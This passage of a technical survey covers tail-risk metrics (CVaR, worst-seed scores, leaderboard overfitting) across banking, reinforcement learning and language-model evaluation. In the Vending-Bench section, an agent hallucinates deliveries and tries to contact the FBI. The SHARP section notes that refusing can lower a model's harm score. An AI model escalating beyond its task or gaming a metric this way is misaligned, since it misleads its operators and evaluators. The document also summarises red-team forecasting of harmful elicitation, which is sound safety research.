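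Banking regulation already uses CVaR as a binding target. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, adopted it in its 2016 market-risk standard, revised in 2019. For banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models, the standard replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, with VaR at 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.34, but expected shortfall is higher when extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution. Supervisors still check the models mainly through VaR, by counting the days on which losses exceed the bank's forecast. At 99%, this should happen on two or three of 250 trading days, and five or more raise the bank's capital requirement. A model can pass this check even if it greatly underestimates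 the size of the losses on those days.

### Reinforcement learning

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR to four kinds of outcome. Two concern stability during training and measure how far performance drops from one evaluation to the next and from its highest level so far. The other two are the final performance of separate training runs and the performance of one finished model over repeated attempts.

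In "Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms," Chan et al. (2020) tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per task, and four algorithms on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. With five runs, CVaR across training runs at any α up to 20% includes only the worst run, so it equals the worst-seed score. Even with 30 runs, a 10% CVaR averages only the worst three.

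The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. On the control tasks, SAC and TD3 had similarly high medians, but SAC was better on every measure of reliability during training. The finished models from both were relatively unreliable. Chan and colleagues rank the algorithms within each task and average the ranks, because reward scales differ between tasks. This keeps one task from dominating the average, but it discards the size of the worst losses, which is the information CVaR adds to VaR.

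Later work has adopted these measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports CVaR over repeated runs of trained cyber-defence agents. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds CVaR scores to a ranking of algorithms for epidemic control, which left the ranks of the best-performing algorithms unchanged.

### Language models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use CVaR as their main score for social harm. They gave 11 language models 901 prompts on sensitive subjects. Three language models acted as judges, and their combined assessments gave each response a harm score between 0 and 1 on bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. If h₁ to h₄ are the four scores, the combined harm is

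H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

and the loss is −ln(1 − H). The CVaR covers the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Mean loss | 5% CVaR of loss | 5% CVaR of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 0.984 |
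| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide large differences in the tail, and report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but their overall results don't support this. CVaR ranks the 11 models in the same order as the mean, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places. Whenever one model's CVaR is more than double another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The means also differ more than the CVaRs, by a factor of about 14 from best to worst, compared with five.

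The last column shows the same saturation as pass/fail CVaR, since 10 of the 11 models score above 0.96. The logarithm separates them by stretching the top of the scale, so that H = 0.99 becomes a loss of 4.6 and H = 0.999 becomes 6.9. Differences among the worst models therefore depend on whether the judges can reliably distinguish scores this extreme. The choice of scale matters for any leaderboard based on CVaR, because a transformation that preserves the order of individual losses can still change the order of the models' tail averages.

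Abhishek and colleagues could separate 80% of the model pairs by resampling the prompts, and they recommend sorting models into tiers instead of ranking each one. The resampling doesn't cover variation between responses to the same prompt, since each model answered each prompt once. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out best. A model can also lower its score by refusing to answer.

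Abhishek and colleagues also suggest using CVaR as a pass mark, excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen limit, whatever its average. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for approving agents for business use by finding the cheapest level of human review at which the agent and its reviewers reach a target success rate. An organisation can add a CVaR limit to this procedure where the severity of failures matters. Developers can also train for the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model trained to work at several CVaR levels, which performs almost as well as models trained separately for each level.

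### Failures rarer than any in the sample

CVaR describes the worst outcomes in the sample, but a deployed model may receive millions of times more queries than its evaluators tested. If 1,000 queries produce no harmful output, the failure rate could still be about three in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rarer failures by measuring how close each query came to causing one.

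Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They aim to forecast the level of p that only one query in n exceeds, which is a VaR over queries with α = 1/n. To do this, they convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to larger n.

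On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives about 2.7, so the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has a probability above about one in 460. For one query in 100,000, the forecast rises to about one in 60.

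Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. With errors this large, forecasts that differ by less than a factor of ten are weak evidence of which model is safer.

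Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk. Their forecasts are off by a factor of about 20 on average when they start from 1,000 queries.

The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data and that ten queries are enough to locate it. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, but attackers change their requests after seeing what fails. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as in the evaluation, and not for millions or billions of queries.

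Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of computation. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities. This takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. To count any useful answer, they had to sample at least 100 responses per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to get by with fewer samples. It steers a model to produce harmful responses more often, then weights each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the steered model.

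## Worst-seed reporting and the number of seeds

A worst-seed score describes a training recipe, while pass^k and worst-group accuracy usually describe a single trained model. The score matters most to someone who will train only once with the recipe and must use the resulting model.

### Why one recipe gives different models

The seed can affect several parts of training. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to locate items on a computer screen, uses the seed to choose 8,000 training prompts, shuffle them and sample the model's answers during reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the seed sets the starting values of some newly added weights and the order of the training data. Small early differences can grow because each update builds on the ones before it.

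Training runs with identical settings can produce different models. *InftyThink+* (2026) repeated a reinforcement-learning run three times with the same configuration, and accuracy on mathematics problems differed moderately between the runs. The paper attributes this to nondeterminism in the computing system.

*Let's Play Again* (2019) treats each trained Atari agent as a fixed "seeded model" and measures how much that agent's results vary from run to run, to separate this variation from training variation.

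### Evidence from robots and image classifiers

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with one algorithm, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two sets of five, and the sets' averages differed with a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally suggest two different algorithms. The p-value may overstate the evidence for a difference, because ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways. Splitting ten normally distributed scores into the best five and the worst five typically gives a p-value near 0.003.

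Even so, the experiment shows how far apart two five-seed averages of the same algorithm can be. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some authors also reported only their best few runs.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. Its accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely consider a gap of that size significant. These extremes are close to what a normal distribution would produce in 10,000 draws, so they don't indicate unusually bad seeds. The worst of five seeds would average about 89.75%.

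Seeds can matter far more on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained the image classifier ResNet-50 with 50 seeds and fine-tuned a larger one, BiT, with 30. They tested the models on ordinary images from the ImageNet collection, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

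| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 seeds | BiT, 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If scores are roughly normal, the worst of 50 ResNet models would score about 14% on pixelated images, more than five points below the mean, while the worst on ordinary images would be only about 0.2 points below the mean. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary images correlates only weakly with accuracy on distorted ones, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score offers little protection. They call a training recipe underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, and they show that such models can behave differently on other data.

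They found the same pattern in medicine and language. The performance of ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In a pronoun task, 100 versions of the language model BERT had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between each version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A worst-seed score on ordinary test data would not have revealed either problem.

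*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to medical imaging. It adds seed variation to an earlier model of false claims that one method beats another. Its simulations show that researchers need stronger evidence to claim an improvement when they account for this variation.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models on mathematics problems. They ran each finished model with 20 seeds, so the seeds measure variation between evaluation runs. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, scores varied by up to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but independent runs on 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure is probably a range.

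Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested reinforcement-learning variants of R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, and found that most showed no significant improvement over the original. The developers of three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15%, but in the re-test the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the original. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, had robust gains across benchmarks. The re-test covered one finished DeepScaleR model, so it doesn't show how often the same training recipe would produce a model as good.

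Evaluation noise also lowers worst-seed scores. Suppose five training seeds produced models that all had a true score of 28.7% on AIME'24. With R1-Distill's standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, testing each model once would give an average worst score of 23.1%. Averaging ten evaluation runs per model, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks, would raise this to 26.9%.

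Several 2026 papers repeated the reinforcement-learning stage itself. Besides *WinDOM*, they include *Correctness vs Efficiency* on programming, *The Illusion of Diversity* on mathematics, *PRIOR* on questions about images and charts, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* on software and terminal tasks. Each used three training runs per setting.

| Study | Parameters | Spread between training runs |
|---|---|---|
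| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | standard deviation of about 0.5 points or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion | standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion | standard deviation of 0.2 or 1.1, depending on the starting model |
| *WinDOM* | 4 billion | range of 0.4 to 0.9 |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 8 billion | range of 1.6 to 2.0, mostly evaluation noise |

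With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the worst of three seeds is on average 0.4 points below the mean, so worst-seed reporting would add little. But three seeds measure the spread very poorly. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from half to six times the measured one. In *PRIOR*, one starting model gave a spread more than five times as large as the other, but a ratio that extreme would occur about 6% of the time even if the true spreads were equal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found more variation, with training noise about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

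Small differences between seeds can still decide a close comparison. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with a variant called Cue-GRPO. On AIME problems, the pass@1 scores with three seeds were:

| Seed | Cue-GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% |

GRPO has the higher pass@1 with two of the three seeds, but Cue-GRPO has the higher mean and the higher worst score. The main experiment used seed 42, the only seed with which Cue-GRPO leads on pass@1. Cue-GRPO's lead on pass@256 is more secure because it appears with all three seeds.

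### More seeds give a lower score

Suppose the scores of a recipe's models are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The worst score averages 65.8 with three seeds, 64.2 with five, 62.3 with ten and 59.8 with 30. A team can therefore gain an average of six points by training three models instead of 30. If a better recipe had a mean of 73 and the same standard deviation, its worst score would average 62.8 with 30 seeds, and it would usually lose to the first recipe tested with three.

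Worst-group accuracy has a similar downward bias, but its groups are fixed, so with enough data the measured minimum approaches the true one. Seeds are practically unlimited, so a worst-seed score has no fixed true value until someone specifies the number of seeds.

Running only a few seeds can also miss a serious problem. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, about 30% of 100 training runs failed on a task that requires swinging a pendulum upright. At that rate, three seeds would have a 34% chance of showing no failures, and five would have a 17% chance. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, and the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three.

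### An estimate that doesn't penalise extra seeds

The repair is to fix a number m and estimate the expected worst score among m seeds, however many seeds the team has trained. If a team trains S models, with S at least m, it can take every possible selection of m models, note the lowest score in each, and average these minima. Sorting the scores from lowest, x₁, to highest, x_S, gives the same result more quickly:

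expected minimum = sum over i from 1 to S − m + 1 of x_i × C(S − i, m − 1) / C(S, m)

The weight on x_i is the share of selections in which x_i is the lowest score. If x_i is the lowest, the other m − 1 scores must come from the S − i scores above it.

Suppose five seeds score 62, 66, 70, 73 and 79, and m is 3. Of the ten ways to choose three seeds, six have a minimum of 62, three have a minimum of 66 and one has a minimum of 70. The estimate of the expected worst score among three seeds is the average of these minimums, (6 × 62 + 3 × 66 + 70)/10 = 64.0. The worst score among all five seeds is 62, and the mean is 70.

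Each selection is a fair sample of m seeds, so the estimate is unbiased for any distribution of scores, provided the seeds are independent and the team reports all of them. Extra seeds now make the result more precise without lowering it on average. The table uses normally distributed scores with mean 70 and standard deviation 5.

| Seeds trained | Average raw worst score | Average estimate for m = 3 | Standard error of the estimate |
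|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 62.3 | 65.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the minimum of a selection is 1 only when every result in it is a pass. Averaging the minima therefore gives the unbiased formula for pass^k, with m in place of k and S in place of n. The same averaging also works for graded scores from repeated runs of one model.

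### The worst run in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports the worst of five runs by a single trained model. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a daily fee of $2. Its score is its final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. In its shortest run, the model wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine and eventually tried to contact the FBI.

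A human who played once ended with 844 dollars, the highest result in the worst-run column. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that each model, with five runs, had more chances of a bad outcome. With one human run, the only fair comparison is at m = 1, which is the mean, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean is 2,218 dollars against the human's 844.

The worst-run score also rewards inactivity. An agent can send at most 2,000 messages, and the fastest tools advance the clock by five minutes. An agent that bought nothing and used only those tools would finish after about seven days with roughly 486 dollars, which would beat every model's worst run in the study. The successor benchmark ranks models by the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

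### Other ways to report seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs across tasks and seeds. It gives a stable ranking from few runs because it ignores extreme results, which also makes it unsuitable as a tail metric. If four seeds score 90% and one scores 40%, the interquartile mean is 90%.

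They also propose performance profiles, which plot the share of runs scoring above each threshold. In the same example, the curve would show that a fifth of the runs fall short of 90%. Bootstrap intervals show how uncertain the curve is. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) explains that one method stochastically dominates another if its profile is higher at every threshold. Its expected minimum is then also higher for every m. When the curves cross, ranking the methods on a leaderboard still requires choosing a single number.

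A tolerance interval is a range that contains the scores of a given share of all possible seeds, at a given confidence. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends these intervals and illustrates them with 50 training runs. The worst observed score can serve as the lower end of such an interval. The chance that the worst of S seeds falls in the bottom 10% of all possible scores is 1 − 0.9^S, which exceeds 95% from S = 29. With 29 seeds, a team can therefore be 95% confident that at least 90% of future models will score no lower than its worst one. At the same confidence, that share is only 55% with five seeds and 37% with three.

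*Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) used tolerance intervals to compare training settings and found that more reuse of stored experience improved the worst runs. For pass/fail outcomes, an ordinary interval for a proportion is enough. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), when all 50 seeds succeed, the 95% interval for a new seed's success probability is 92.9% to 100%.

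With enough seeds, a low percentile is a simple alternative. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the 5th percentile of 100 seeds, averaged over 48 control tasks. For performance over all of training, PPO has a higher median than SAC (28.9% vs. 26.4%) but a lower 5th percentile (20.6% vs. 22.2%). But with five seeds, a 5th percentile is little more than the minimum.

### Who needs to know about the worst seed

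A developer who trains ten models with different seeds and ships one has little reason to care how the other nine perform. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that developers should optimise the seed as they would the learning rate or any other training setting. He also considers it risky to compare methods by varying only the seed. More than half of the 85 computational-linguistics papers he examined used seeds in this way or another he considers risky. The relevant evidence for a shipped model is its own performance on fresh data, because choosing the best of many models inflates its score on the data used to choose it. Results from D'Amour and colleagues suggest adding stress tests, because a good score on ordinary test data reveals little about how the chosen model handles unfamiliar inputs.

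A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' data gets a new seed, and so does a company that updates its model every month. They could train several models and pick one, but only if they can afford it and have a test that exposes the bad ones. If a robot learns while operating, its users can't discard a bad run before it causes failures. For all these users, m should match the number of models they will depend on. A company that trains a separate model for each of ten sites would want the expected minimum of ten runs.

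Researchers also need several seeds to claim that one recipe is better than another, although the mean is usually the right statistic for that claim. The expected minimum becomes useful when two recipes have similar means but one occasionally fails.

### Models too costly to train twice

A developer who can't repeat a whole training run may still be able to repeat its last stage. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with three seeds from the same intermediate model. The original run had an accuracy of 69.2% on trivia questions, and the other two had 67.7% and 67.2%. The paper cautions that these results don't measure variation across the full pipeline. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. They found statistically significant differences between the five pretrained versions in both accuracy and gender associations,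 which reseeding only the fine-tuning would have missed.

Developers can also retrain a smaller model many times. Its spread between seeds might serve as a cautious estimate for the larger model, since the smaller model varied more in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. But two model sizes with three seeds each are weak evidence, and D'Amour and colleagues' larger image classifier varied more than the smaller one on images with changed contrast.

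If neither option is feasible, the developer can disclose how many full training runs took place, including abandoned ones, and test the finished model repeatedly. A single training run supports claims about that model but gives no estimate of how much the recipe's results vary. A leaderboard should leave the worst-seed entry blank for a model trained with only one seed, because treating its only score as the worst would favour its developer over those who ran more seeds.

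## Repeated submissions and overfitting to the test set

A developer who tests many models on the same data and publishes the best result will usually report a score that is too high, because the best result partly reflects luck. A leaderboard extends this selection to many entrants, who can also use past scores to design their next submissions. Some of the resulting gains vanish on fresh data, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Luck affects tail metrics more than averages because tail metrics depend on fewer results. The size of the difference depends on the metric and on whether the luck comes from the runs or from the test items.

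### How lucky the best entry is

Suppose 100 entrants submit equally good systems with independent results. Their measured scores roughly follow a bell curve around the true score, and the highest of the 100 is on average 2.5 standard errors above it. If the score is average accuracy on 10,000 examples and the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the winner's score is about one point too high. If the score is instead accuracy on a group of 100 examples that is clearly the hardest, with the same true accuracy, the standard error is four points and the winner's score is about ten points too high.

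The standard error matters more than the number of entries. The best score among ten entries is 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best among 1,000 is 3.2 too high. Increasing the entries a hundredfold only roughly doubles the excess, while cutting the test examples a hundredfold multiplies it by ten.

The excess is smaller when no group is clearly the hardest. With 16 groups of 100 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in every group, one system's measured worst-group accuracy averages 72.7%. The best of 100 such scores averages about 77.6%, which is below the true worst-group accuracy of 80%, but the winner would average only 72.7% on a fresh test set. This drop of 4.9 points is still about twice the 2.5 points that a winner selected by average accuracy on the same 1,600 examples would lose.

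### Luck in runs and luck in tasks

An agent can score well because it happened to succeed on tasks that it sometimes fails. New runs on the same tasks remove this luck. An agent can also score well because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it, and only new tasks can reveal that.

For DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, luck in the run and luck in the choice of tasks contribute about equally to a single pass's standard error of 2.1 points. Among 100 independent, equally good agents with the same standard error, the top score after one pass would be about five points too high. Running the winner again on the same 500 tasks would remove about half of this excess, but removing the rest would require new tasks.

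Pass^k is especially sensitive to luck in the runs. If 100 agents each had an 80% chance of success on every task in a 50-task benchmark, with ten runs per task, the highest measured pass^8 would average about 28.5%, although the true value is 16.8%. The highest measured pass^1 would be only about 4.5 points too high. Part of this difference is a matter of scale. An agent with a true pass^8 of 28.5% on equally hard tasks would have a success probability of 85.5%, so the pass^8 error corresponds to 5.5 points of success probability, not much more than the 4.5 points for pass^1.

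An entrant can benefit from run luck by submitting the same agent repeatedly, but can benefit from task luck only by submitting agents that succeed on different tasks.

### How far one result can move a score

The sensitivity of a score is the most the score can change when one result is replaced. For the average of n results between 0 and 1, it is 1/n.

Replacing one example in a group of size g changes that group's accuracy by at most 1/g. Worst-group accuracy can't change by more than the largest change in any group's accuracy, so its sensitivity is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group. This assumes that the new example belongs to the same group as the old one, which keeps the group sizes fixed.

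For conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the result follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. With n losses between 0 and 1, CVaR is the minimum over thresholds v of

v + (1/(αn)) × sum of max(loss − v, 0)

Replacing one loss changes one term of the sum by at most 1. The expression therefore changes by at most 1/(αn) at every threshold, so its minimum also changes by at most 1/(αn).

For pass^k, the replaced result can be a whole task or a single run. Replacing a whole task moves pass^k by at most 1/M on a benchmark with M tasks, the same as for the average. Replacing a single run can have a larger effect on that task's estimate. The unbiased estimate for a task with c successes in n runs is C(c,k)/C(n,k), and changing one success to a failure lowers it by C(c − 1,k − 1)/C(n,k). This drop is largest when every run had succeeded (c = n), where it equals k/n. The same change lowers the task's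 success rate by 1/n, so flipping one run can move pass^k up to k times as far as pass^1. With ten runs and k = 8, a single failure lowers the estimate for a task with no other failures from 100% to 20%, and its success rate from 100% to 90%.

| Score | Result replaced | Largest change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | one example | 1/n | 0.01 points with 10,000 examples |
| Worst-group accuracy | one example | 1/(smallest group size) | 1 point with a smallest group of 100 |
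| 5% CVaR of losses | one example | 1/(αn) | 0.2 points with 10,000 examples |
| pass^1 | one run | 1/(nM) | 0.01 points with 507 tasks, 20 runs each |
| pass^20 | one run | k/(nM) | 0.2 points with 507 tasks, 20 runs each |
| Worst-seed score | one trained model | 1 | 100 points |

Worst-group accuracy and CVaR are more sensitive than an average to the particular test items, which entrants can overfit to. Pass^k is more sensitive than an average to individual runs, which the organisers can repeat, but not to particular items. The worst-seed score depends heavily on single training runs, but if all the models are tested on the same examples, one example moves it no further than it moves an average.

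### Guarantees when entrants learn from past scores

The calculation for 100 independent entries assumes that nobody used the test scores to design an entry. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the theory with and without this assumption. If t models are chosen without reference to the n test examples, the largest error is of the order of √((log t)/n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the largest error can reach the order of √(t/n). Ignoring constant factors, these errors are 2 and 10 points for 100 models and 10,000 examples. For the same number of models on a group of 100 examples, they are 21 and 100 points.

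*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces errors of this larger size. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits random answers to a set of yes/no questions many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. The vote adds up the small advantages of the kept submissions. After 100 submissions, it would score about 52% on a test of 10,000 questions but about 71% on a test of 100.

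A worst-group leaderboard can reduce the number of test examples an attacker has to work on. If a model is clearly weakest on one group of 100 examples, its published score is its accuracy on that group, so the attacker can vary the answers there and leave the others alone. When the model is almost equally weak on several groups, the attacker learns less from the score because they can't tell which group determined it.

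A leaderboard can limit such attacks by not publishing exact scores. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) analyses answers with random noise added to satisfy differential privacy, which means that replacing any one test example barely changes the probability of any answer. If one test example were swapped for a fresh one, the developer would receive nearly the same answers and build nearly the same model, so the model must do about as well on the original example as on the fresh one. This holds for every test example, so the test score must be close to the score on new data.

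When a leaderboard publishes exact average scores, the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of submissions. If the leaderboard adds suitable noise to the scores, the number needed grows only with the square root of the number of submissions. The guarantee assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It also extends to any score that changes by at most about 1/n when one of the n test examples is replaced.

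Tail metrics with higher sensitivity get a weaker guarantee. Bassily and colleagues' bound on the expected error is proportional to the sensitivity times n. This product is 1 for an average, 20 for a 5% CVaR, and 100 for worst-group accuracy with 10,000 examples and a smallest group of 100. For worst-group accuracy, an evaluator can get a better bound by treating each group as a separate test set. The ordinary guarantee then applies to each group's average, with the group's size in place of n. *Typical Stability* (2016) also gives guarantees for statistics that usually stay close to their expected value.

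All these guarantees concern overfitting and do not correct the downward bias of a minimum. Bassily and colleagues define the correct answer as the score's expected value on a fresh test set of the same size. In the example with 16 equally accurate groups, that expected value is 72.7%, although each group's true accuracy is 80%.

The bounds also describe the worst case, in which an analyst may use any strategy, including one designed to find errors. A large bound shows how much overfitting is possible, but ordinary developers may cause less.

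### Kaggle and ImageNet

Ordinary competition has caused much less overfitting than is possible in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each on Kaggle, a platform where entrants compete to make the best predictions on a dataset. Kaggle splits the test data into a public set, whose scores entrants see during the competition, and a private set, which determines the winners. If entrants had overfitted to the public set, their scores would have been lower on the private set.

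Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting from repeated submissions. Even among the best submissions, the possible effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. They conclude that differences between the public and private data may be a more pressing problem than test set reuse, and question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to tail metrics. The competitions were scored by accuracy and other measures that use all the examples, such as logistic loss, and many had thousands of public test examples. Several of the exceptions had very small test sets. One competition on classifying reviews received 3,528 submissions for 400 public examples, and another received 3,307 for 209. Those sizes are typical of the smallest group in a benchmark, such as the one in CivilComments, which has 520 comments. But small private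 test sets are noisy too, so some of the gap in these competitions may be noise rather than overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues also warn against using changes in rank to measure overfitting. When many entrants have nearly equal scores, noise alone can reorder them on new data. Tail metrics have larger standard errors, so rankings based on them would change more even if nobody had overfitted.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures closely and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Classifiers' accuracy was lower on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10, far more than chance could explain.

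The ranking of models hardly changed on the new images, and the better models lost less accuracy. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead on the old images became an 11-point lead on the new ones. If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, since their developers had more time to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues instead attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of it to a statistical bias in matching the new images to the old ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

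The evidence from tuning on small datasets is less reassuring. *Overtuning* occurs when a search for the best training settings ends with settings that do worse on test data than ones it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) observed at least some overtuning in about 40% of searches.

### Why similar models share their luck

Mania and colleagues offer an explanation for why overfitting on ImageNet is mild. They compared 66 classifiers and counted how often two of them were both right or both wrong about the same image. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen for 62% of images, but it happened for 85%. When two models get the same images right, a test set that happens to favor one also tends to favor the other, so testing both gives little more chance of an unusually high score than testing one.

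For equally accurate models, the size of this effect depends on how often they disagree. Models with these classifiers' accuracy and independent errors would disagree on 38% of images, but the real ones disagree on 15%. The variance of the difference between two scores is proportional to the disagreement rate, so the spread of scores due to luck shrinks to √(0.15/0.38), or about 0.63, of its value under independence. The best score among 100 equally good models would then be about 1.6 standard errors too high instead of 2.5. On the group of 100 examples, this reduces the excess from ten points to about six.

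The size of the test set mattered more. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure the accuracy of over 257,000 models to within one point, with 95% probability, even ignoring similarity between models. Accounting for similarity raises the number about fourfold. With a group of only 100 examples, even a single model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a measured accuracy more than one point off about 70% of the time. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) argues that overfitting is of little concern when experimenters design their models without using the test set, because machine-learning test sets typically contain at least 10,000 examples. The worst group in such a test set may contain far fewer.

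Models may also be less similar in the tail than on ordinary examples. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy varied far more between seeds on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. Those differences were mostly real, so choosing the best seed would have improved true accuracy. But when models disagree more, the chance errors in their test scores are also less correlated, which leaves more room for overfitting if the worst group consists of unusual inputs.

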